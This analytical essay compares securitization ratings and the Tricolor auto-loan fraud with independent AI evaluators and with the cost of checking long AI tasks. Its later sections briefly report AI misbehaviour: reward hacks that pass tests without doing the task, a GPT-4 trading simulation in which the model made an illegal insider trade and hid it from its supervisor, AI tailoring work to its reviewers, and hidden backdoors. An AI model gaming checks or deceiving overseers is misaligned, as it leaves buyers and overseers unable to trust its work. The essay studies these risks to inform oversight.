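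The Council of the EU and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on October 21, 2026. According to *EU Securitization Reform Gains Momentum* (Hintze, 2026), the deal should reduce buyers' due diligence work and cut the number of mandatory reporting fields by at least 35 percent. For pools of many small debts, such as credit card balances, sellers could report more of the data as totals. Capital requirements would fall for a new "resilient" category of low-risk securities. The changes will probably take effect in the second quarter of 2027, although market participants were still waiting for the details in early December.

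Under the deal, EU authorities would also supervise the outside firms that verify the STS label, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU securitisation deal balances simpler lending with tougher risk controls* (2026). That supervision would matter more if buyers began to rely on those firms as they once relied on rating agencies.

### Tricolor's missing collateral

Tricolor was a Texas used-car dealer that lent money to its customers, many of whom had no credit score. It raised more than $1.9 billion by selling bonds backed by those loans and filed for bankruptcy on September 10, 2025. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025) that the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral to lenders and investors but had only $1.4 billion.

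Prosecutors say that Tricolor pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered its records to make nearly worthless loans look sound. In its August 2026 complaint, the SEC also alleges that some loans were fictitious and used fake vehicle identification numbers (Romero, 2026, *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*). Two finance executives pleaded guilty in December 2025, and the former chief operating officer did so later (Law360, *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). The founder and chief executive, Daniel Chu, pleaded not guilty, and his trial was set for October 19, 2026.

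Investors got no warning from the bonds' ratings. In May 2025 the rating agency KBRA (2025) upgraded 13 classes of Tricolor notes. In June it rated a new $217 million deal after reviewing loan data, the company's operations and the legal documents. On the day of the bankruptcy, KBRA's published list still had seven classes at AAA, with about $404 million outstanding. Two of them had started at BB and BBB and risen as borrowers paid off loans. In December, after three missed interest payments, KBRA cut all 34 of its Tricolor ratings to D, for default, and withdrew them because it had too little information to maintain them.

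We can't tell from a missed interest payment how much of their money the AAA investors will eventually lose. *Colorblind?*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of an investor lawsuit, cites an analysis for the bankruptcy trustee that found 31,408 double-pledged loans and 6,960 fictitious ones, together about 31 percent of the value the bond trusts should have received. The senior class with the least protection could withstand the loss of 53 percent of its pool. If the false loans were spread evenly, the genuine loans could still lose almost a third of their value before that class lost money. But the false loans may not be spread evenly, and the double-pledged ones may lead to ownership disputes.

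Junior investors are much worse off. Their notes had traded at about full value before the bankruptcy and fell to less than 10 percent of face value, according to their complaint.

Several firms were in a position to notice the problem. Octus' *Tricolor Implosion Creates First-of-Its-Kind Auto Loan Securitization Litigation With Industrywide Implications* describes two lawsuits by holders of about $270 million of junior notes. One accuses Wilmington Trust of failing to confirm, as its contract required, that it held the original loan documents. The other accuses JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third, which lent to Tricolor and sold its bonds, of ignoring two audits. The investors say one of the audits, from 2024, found that almost half of the customers' payments had gone to the wrong bank account. Tricolor also allegedly stopped the auditor from completing a test for double-pledged loans.

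The banks reply that Tricolor deceived them too and that they lost heavily on their own loans to it. They describe the audit findings as "tangential discrepancies" that did not point to fraud. They also argue that they had no duty to investigate for investors, because the bonds were sold privately to sophisticated institutions under Rule 144A. If a court accepts this, buyers in such deals will have even less reason to assume that the selling bank has checked the loans for them.

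Because these sales were private, the American loan-data rule did not apply to Tricolor. But publishing the data might not have exposed the fraud, since Tricolor would have supplied the false records itself. A large stake in the company did not guarantee honesty either. Chu owned 27.5 percent of Tricolor, and prosecutors say he took $6.25 million in bonus payments about three weeks before the bankruptcy.

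### Does disclosure make checking cheaper?

Standardized data makes some kinds of analysis much easier. The Citigroup RMBS held 4,507 mortgages, so the 105 facts required for every loan would make about 473,000 entries. A computer can sort these in seconds if every seller uses the same format. But the seller must first pay to have the entries collected and checked, and can try to recover that cost through the price or avoid it by selling privately.

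Requiring each buyer to check can raise the total cost, because buyers may repeat each other's work. Suppose 20 investors each paid for their own review of about 450 loans in the Citigroup deal, a 10 percent sample, at the earlier assumed price of $200 a loan. Together they would spend $1.8 million, while a single shared review would cost $90,000. Publishing outside reviews saves more than requiring every buyer to start again, provided that the reviewer is careful and the seller doesn't control which loans it sees. Economists who favor opacity would object that even published reviews could make the debt harder to trade.

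Double pledging is easy to miss even in a complete loan tape, because each copy of the loan looks normal on its own. A computer can find the duplicates quickly by comparing vehicle identification numbers across all the lenders' lists, but no single buyer can gather those lists. The investors say that a junior analyst at one of Tricolor's lenders finally spotted the fraud in August 2025.

Checking the seller's records could also have taken little effort. Prosecutors say that in a secretly recorded call that month, Chu discussed how to explain the discrepancies to lenders. He acknowledged that it "would be a problem" if an auditor came and asked Tricolor to show the loan data on a screen.

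## Are AI evaluators placed as the rating agencies were?

AI developers have begun letting outside evaluators examine their models and safety practices. As with the rating agencies, the company under review picks the evaluator, and most readers can't check the report themselves. But some evaluators take no money from developers, and no rule yet makes a purchase depend on the evaluators' findings.

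### The terms in late 2026

In September 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are supposed to study that evidence and publish their conclusions.

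The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

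OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce, also a nonprofit, gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the position of a rating agency with two of the new arrangements.

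| | Agency rating a CDO | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The seller | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays | The seller | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Access | Ratings of the RMBS slices, usually without loan data | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected test records |
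| Control over the report | The agency decides, but the seller can drop it and try another | METR writes it, and Anthropic can require removals in preset categories | Transluce writes it, OpenAI can request removals, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Who relies on it | Investors and bank capital rules | The public and policymakers | The public, policymakers and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

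Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may then tell the public what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the terms. OpenAI can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work.

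NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Still, the terms have improved since June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

### Evaluators who need access more than fees

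METR refuses payment from AI developers, which removes the most obvious reason to please them. Companies do give it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR raises its money from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

But METR can't examine unreleased models or internal safety practices without the developer's cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, discloses how this dependence affected the work. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR contested relatively few of the removals the companies wanted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, but it stands by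 its conclusions.

A developer's right to withdraw quietly from an evaluation resembles a CDO seller's right to drop a strict rating agency. But the CDO seller still needed a rating, so it had to find an agency that would give it one. A developer can usually sell its model without any outside assessment, which makes it easier to walk away but also gives the developer less reason to look for an evaluator who will approve anything.

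METR has published at least one significant disagreement with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review. An evaluator can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion under such terms, but this case doesn't show how often evaluators hold back.

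Short visits may also limit what evaluators find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organization, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months. Transluce's first pilot lasts six weeks, although Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Who else could pay?

Other evaluators do take developers' money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the field as living on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up approving whatever they see. They list several other possible sources of money:

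- insurers
- a pool of money run by a regulator
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated work
- a levy on the whole industry
- a combination of these

With a levy of 0.1 percent of revenue, developers with combined revenue of $71 billion would pay as much in a year as METR raised in those six months.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers are especially promising, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, although that incentive did not stop AIG from underestimating its risks. They acknowledge there is little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work, and recommend more research instead of choosing one. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain from greater demand for audits.

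In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose requiring developers to pay into a common fund. The fund's administrator would assign an evaluator to each job and pay for the work. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they examine. The fund would also hold money for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

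Parts of this have precedents. Public companies pay fees that help fund the American body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their products. The important change from issuer-pays would be that developers could no longer choose their evaluators, though they would still pay for the evaluations.

### A simulation of evaluators who depend on developers

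*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. An evaluator scores their models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and customers, investors and a regulator respond to the scores and to accidents. Each run covers 40 monthly rounds. In one version, fixed rules determine everyone's decisions, and in another, language models decide for the developers, investors and regulator.

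Dave and colleagues then turned the evaluator into a business with four changes:

1. Developers can pay to submit several versions of a model, and only the best score counts.
2. Paying developers learn most of how a new benchmark weighs different skills.
3. Some developers get extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.
4. The evaluator collects the fees and can also raise money from investors.

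None of these changes makes the evaluator more lenient, but scores can still rise because a developer with many attempts benefits from luck. If ten equally good versions receive scores with independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Ratings shopping inflates credit ratings in the same way.

In two pairs of runs with language models, the business version widened the gap between published scores and how well the models served customers by 0.011 and 0.008, on a scale where most of the developers' skills start between 0.25 and 0.55. Developers cut safety spending by about one percentage point of their budgets. One developer, Apex, gained eight points of market share while cutting its safety spending by about two points.

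Market concentration rose in 30 runs with fixed rules and fell in the two with language models, but neither result is statistically firm. Dave and colleagues removed the usual delay before scores affect the market, to make the effect as large as possible. They present the simulation as a source of ideas to test, and two pairs of runs are too few to support a stronger claim.

The simulation fits commercial leaderboards, which rank models publicly, better than it fits METR or Transluce. Dave and colleagues cite Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of a model on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. METR does not charge for its risk assessments, and in its report on four developers it tried not to invite comparisons between them.

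### What would bring the two cases closer?

No capital rule or investment mandate gives an AI evaluator's finding the power that such rules gave an AAA rating.

But new laws are making evaluations more important to developers. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers but doesn't specify who approves them. Developers will therefore need an auditor, as CDO sellers needed a rating agency. The law would be more like the old capital rules if the audit result also determined who could buy the model.

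A pilot program that Connecticut passed in May 2026 lets the state approve up to five evaluators. Companies that pass their checks can use the result as evidence in civil cases, so a favorable finding is worth money to a company that expects lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defense. If an agency could buy only models that had passed, the evaluator's finding would become permission to buy. Their proposal also includes protections that CDO investors lacked, such as a body that checks the auditors and standard contracts to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor.

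A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Rating agencies had similar protection before 2008.

A common grade would also make evaluations easier to write into rules. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how thoroughly an auditor has checked a developer, not how safe its models are. Level 1 matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at level 4, which is not yet feasible. Buyers might still read a higher level as a sign of a better product. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a specific version and use of a system, whereas investors used the same AAA grade for company bonds and CDOs.

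Any letter grade for safety would currently imply too much precision. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could verify.

### Is the comparison already fair?

Some critics think AI evaluation already has the rating agencies' main weakness. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers choose and pay for their own evaluations, and that this "issuer-pays" model "has failed before". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, even though METR refuses payment. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and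 that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

The reply is that METR and Transluce differ from the agencies in both payment and reliance, and that both matter. Neither earns more by approving more models. METR can also assess a released model without the developer's help, as it did with DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator that can publicly describe what it didn't get to see also gives readers a warning that AAA ratings never carried.

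This reply is convincing about fees, but it doesn't address the risk that evaluators may make the same mistakes as each other, as the rating agencies did about correlation. Kalkar and colleagues cite a similar concern that AI evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same social circles and think about risk in similar ways. If so, a second evaluator from those circles would add little protection. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that people with different assumptions can examine it.

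Buyers also get less from these reports than CDO investors thought they got from a rating. An AAA rating was at least an answer to the investor's main question, whether the bond would pay. Reports by METR and Apollo mostly concern catastrophic risks and give little information about whether a model will do a particular company's work correctly. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators could become very good at answering developers' questions but remain poorly equipped to help the businesses that use AI.

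## Does the cost argument hold for buyers of long AI tasks?

A firm that hands a long task to an AI system gets little help from these evaluations, so it must judge the result itself or take it on trust. The comparison with CDOs suggests it will take it on trust:

1. AI keeps making the work cheaper to produce.
2. Checking takes skilled human time, which doesn't get cheaper.
3. A buyer won't spend more on checking than it gains by using AI.
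4. Buyers will therefore accept long AI work because it looks right or because the seller has a good name.

The conclusion also assumes that the buyer expects faults to be rare or to cost little, or expects someone else to pay for them. Without that expectation, buying unchecked work would not make sense, because the buyer can hire a person if checking costs more than AI saves, just as an investor could stay out of CDOs.

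### A model of cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a similar argument into a model of the whole economy. They rank all tasks by how hard they are for AI, from i = 0 to i = 1, and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge AI systems can draw on, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time until the quality of the result is clear. Firms automate a task if doing so costs less than the wage. They can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a set budget.

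When K doubles, AI can cheaply do twice as many tasks, until it can do them all. But the cost to verify doesn't depend on K, so people can't check any more tasks than before. The "measurability gap" is Catalini and colleagues' term for the difference between the share of tasks AI can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall in what they call the "runaway risk zone".

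The gap can understate the size of that zone. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60 percent of tasks and people can afford to check 50 percent, but only 30 percent are in both groups. The gap is 10 points, but 30 percent of all tasks are in the risk zone, because people can afford to check only half of the tasks AI can cheaply do.

In the model, firms still use AI in this zone because each firm keeps the savings and bears only part of the harm. The amount of harmful work is the number of AI tasks, multiplied by the share that nobody checks and by the degree to which AI departs from what people want. With 1,000 tasks, 60 percent unchecked and a departure of 10 percent, that comes to 60 tasks.

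Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to get harder over time. Experts learn by doing routine work, so automating that work means fewer people become experts. Experts' corrections also become training data, which helps AI take over more of their work.

The cost formulas and the widening gap are theoretical. The gap widens because, in the basic model, computing power doesn't affect the cost to verify. In an extension of the model, AI can do the checking, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues then assume that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI that did the work, which makes its approval much less reliable, but they don't estimate by how much.

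Some of the evidence they cite comes from data, such as a study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits the prediction about future experts, but it doesn't show that firms have become worse at checking.

In the model, the cost of checking also includes waiting for the outcome. A venture capitalist may read a proposal in an afternoon but remain responsible for the investment for years, so the task has a very high verification cost. This matters to a buyer because spending more on reading doesn't remove the wait.

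### What can AI do in 40 hours of human work?

The evaluator METR measures task length by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

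These lengths are rough, because most of the human times in the new tests are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that differences between the people who did the tasks could shift the measured lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put a 40-hour result anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. The doubling time barely changed in the reanalysis.

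AI does worse on ordinary work inside companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, coding agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour ones without human help. In March the figures were 23 and 13 percent. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

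Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with estimates based on benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The real gap would be smaller if employees assigned some tasks nobody could complete. Still, a buyer who relies on a benchmark score for messy work risks making the same mistake as CDO investors who relied on the default record of company bonds.

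### When does a review pay?

Suppose a person would charge $4,000 for a 40-hour task, at $100 an hour, and the price from an AI system is $400. A buyer who uses the AI saves $3,600, enough to pay for 36 hours of review at the same hourly rate. The $400 is an assumption, because public figures for what AI systems cost on tasks this long are scarce. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers use up to $23,000 of coding-agent computing a day, but not how many tasks that buys.

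Assume that a full review takes 12 hours, costs $1,200 and finds 90 percent of hidden faults. A partial review of the riskiest parts takes three hours, costs $300 and finds 40 percent. Let p be the chance that work which looks finished has a hidden fault, and L the extra loss if the fault comes to light only after the buyer has used the work. The expected cost of checking and faults together is

- no review: pL
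- partial review: $300 + 0.6pL
- full review: $1,200 + 0.1pL

A partial review therefore pays once pL exceeds $750, and a full review becomes the best choice above $1,800.

| Loss from a hidden fault (L) | Partial review pays if p is above | Full review is best if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% | Never |
| $5,000 | 15% | 36% |
| $20,000 | 3.8% | 9% |
| $100,000 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.18% |

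The price of the AI affects only the choice between AI and a person, not these thresholds. Even if the AI cost $2,300 a task, the total with a full review would be $3,500, less than the person would cost.

If half of all attempts fail and the buyer immediately notices four in five failures, for example because the program crashes, then 50 of every 100 attempts succeed and another 10 only look successful. The value of p, the share of finished-looking work that is faulty, is then about 17 percent. At that rate, a partial review is worth the money if a fault would cost more than $4,500, and a full review is best above $10,800. Checking is therefore worth the money for most important work at current success rates.

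CDO buyers were in a different position because they thought failure was very unlikely. AI buyers could reach the same position as the systems improve. If p falls to 1 percent, even a partial review pays only when a fault would cost more than $75,000. A buyer who stops checking at that point will be slow to notice if p rises again.

Firms may also skip checks that would be worthwhile if everyone's losses were counted. Suppose a fault has a 5 percent chance of occurring and would do $100,000 of damage, a tenth of it to the firm. The total expected damage is $5,000, which easily justifies a full review, but the firm's share is $500, which is less than even the partial review costs.

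Finding enough reviewers is another problem. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), companies often budget for AI licenses before checking the results, so work piles up at review. If ten agents each finish one 40-hour task a day, full reviews would take 600 hours a week, the work of 15 full-time reviewers.

### How the two purchases compare

| | CDO tranche | Long AI task |
|---|---|---|
| What pays for checking | A fixed stream of interest, divided among layers | Saved wages, which grow with the task |
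| Doing the work again | Impossible | Costs another run |
| Automatic tests | Projections based on assumed defaults | Often available for software and calculations |
| Past experience | A few good years for housing | Many purchases, often with quick results |
| Shared faults | Pools depended on the same housing market | Similar systems may make the same mistakes |
| Source of the evidence | Lenders and sellers | Often the system that did the work |
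| Outside grade | AAA | Usually none for the individual task |

The return per mortgage shrank with each layer of repackaging, but the return on an AI task doesn't have to shrink as the task gets longer. A 400-hour task saves about ten times as much as a 40-hour one, so a buyer can spend ten times as much on checking it.

That is enough unless checking grows much faster than the task. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and discovery, uses a formula in which the cost of checking rises with task length to the power β, where β is at least 1. Suppose length is measured in hours of human work, a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to check, and AI saves 90 percent of the wages. Checking then uses up the whole saving at about 13 hours if β is 1.5, at about 600 hours if β is 1.2, and never if β is 1. These values are only illustrations, but whether very long tasks remain affordable to check depends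 heavily on β.

The effort of checking could well grow faster than the length of the task. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, and each part of such a task may depend on earlier ones. A sample of mortgages gives a fair picture of a pool, but a buyer who reads a tenth of a long program may learn nothing about a fault elsewhere in it.

Buyers can sample whole tasks instead. A firm that buys 1,000 of these 40-hour tasks a year could fully review a random 100 for $120,000, or $120 per task bought. If 17 of the 100 had faults, the firm could estimate its overall fault rate to within about seven percentage points. CDO buyers had no comparable way to learn how often their securities would fail in a housing slump.

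Sampling works less well for rare disasters. Even if all 100 tasks were sound, the true fault rate could be as high as 3 percent. At $100,000 a fault, that rate would justify a full review of every task. The record also goes out of date. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, and buyers will be ordering work unlike anything they have sampled.

### Can the buyer run the task again or use AI to check it?

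Rerunning a task helps less when a model fails at some tasks every time. METR found that GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and always failed on another third. If each attempt at the rest had an independent 50 percent chance, five attempts would produce at least one success on about 66 percent of all the tasks. The figure would be 97 percent if that chance applied to every task. The buyer would also need a way to tell which attempt had succeeded.

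Using two different systems can reveal faults that one system repeats. If each produces faulty work 17 percent of the time and their faults are independent, both will be wrong on about 3 percent of tasks. But if they always fail on the same tasks and in the same way, both will be wrong 17 percent of the time, and comparing their results won't reveal the faults. CDO investors had the same problem with slices that looked separate but depended on the same housing market. Comparing results works better for a calculation than for business advice, where two good answers may differ.

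AI can also reduce the amount of human review needed. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much of an AI tool's output a reviewer had to check to keep errors within a set limit. With a plain tool, the reviewer had to check everything because there was no basis for skipping anything. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49 percent, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check itself as well lowered the share only to 44 percent, took 2.3 times as long, and pushed errors over the limit.

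Having AI look for specific errors is more promising. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that proposes possible errors and then repeatedly tests whether each one is real, since confirming an error can be easier than finding it. The system found errors in published research papers that the original authors confirmed. It also helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of mathematics. These results are evidence against the claim that checking can't get cheaper, although a failure to find errors doesn't prove that none exist.

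### What still works against the buyer

Some faults stay hidden until long after the buyer has paid. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a program that passes all its tests but has a security weakness that causes no trouble until triggered. Repeat buying won't quickly reveal such faults, because the buyer may order hundreds more tasks before the first one fails. If many firms use the same system, they may discover the same weakness at the same time. A seller's warranty would help only if the seller could pay all those claims together, which AIG could not do for CDOs.

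An AI system can also influence what the reviewer sees, because it often writes the tests and the summary as well as the work itself. METR has to look for "reward hacks", in which a system gets a passing score by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal insider trade and hid the real reason from its supervisor without being told to deceive. An AI system can adapt its work to the review, whereas borrowers or lenders who falsified mortgage files had usually done so before the buyer's review began.

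Buyers can reduce this problem by writing their own tests and keeping them where the system can't access them. But a dishonest developer could still plant a backdoor that ordinary testing can't find.

Human reviewers may not look closely either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision that weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. It cites research in which people checked AI answers more carefully when checking was easier or when they could see the consequences of a mistake. A company can require human approval for every task and still get little checking, just as UBS got little from its stress tests.

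Checking also has to be repeated when work passes from one user to the next. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that everyone who wants to rely on a scientific paper has to reconstruct its argument. Firms that use the same AI-written market study would repeat each other's checks unless someone organized a shared review, which nobody did for RMBS investors.

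### Which AI tasks resemble a CDO?

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how much of the checking a computer can do. Routine bug fixes need little human effort, however much of the work AI does. Standard reports are also routine, but a person has to read them, so the human effort grows with the amount of work. New research and business strategy need the most human effort, because people must define the goal and judge the result.

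AI is also weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff could recognize the failures, but a buyer without such experts might have accepted the designs.

| Task | Comparison with a CDO | Reason |
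|---|---|---|
| Software or calculations with thorough tests written by the buyer | Misleading | A computer does most of the checking, and the buyer can rerun failures |
| Standard reports bought in large numbers | Weak | People must read them, but a sample reveals the fault rate |
| One-off research or strategy | Strong | Few people can judge it, and the results may take years |
| Security of complex software | Strong | Tests can miss rare faults, and others may bear much of the damage |
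| Risk estimates that many firms get from similar systems | Strong | One shared mistake can hurt all of them at once |

A single purchase can fall into more than one row. A buyer who orders a 40-hour payment program can test whether it adds up customers' bills correctly and rerun the task if it doesn't. The same tests may not show whether a thief could get into the program, so the buyer needs a security expert or has to rely on the seller for that.
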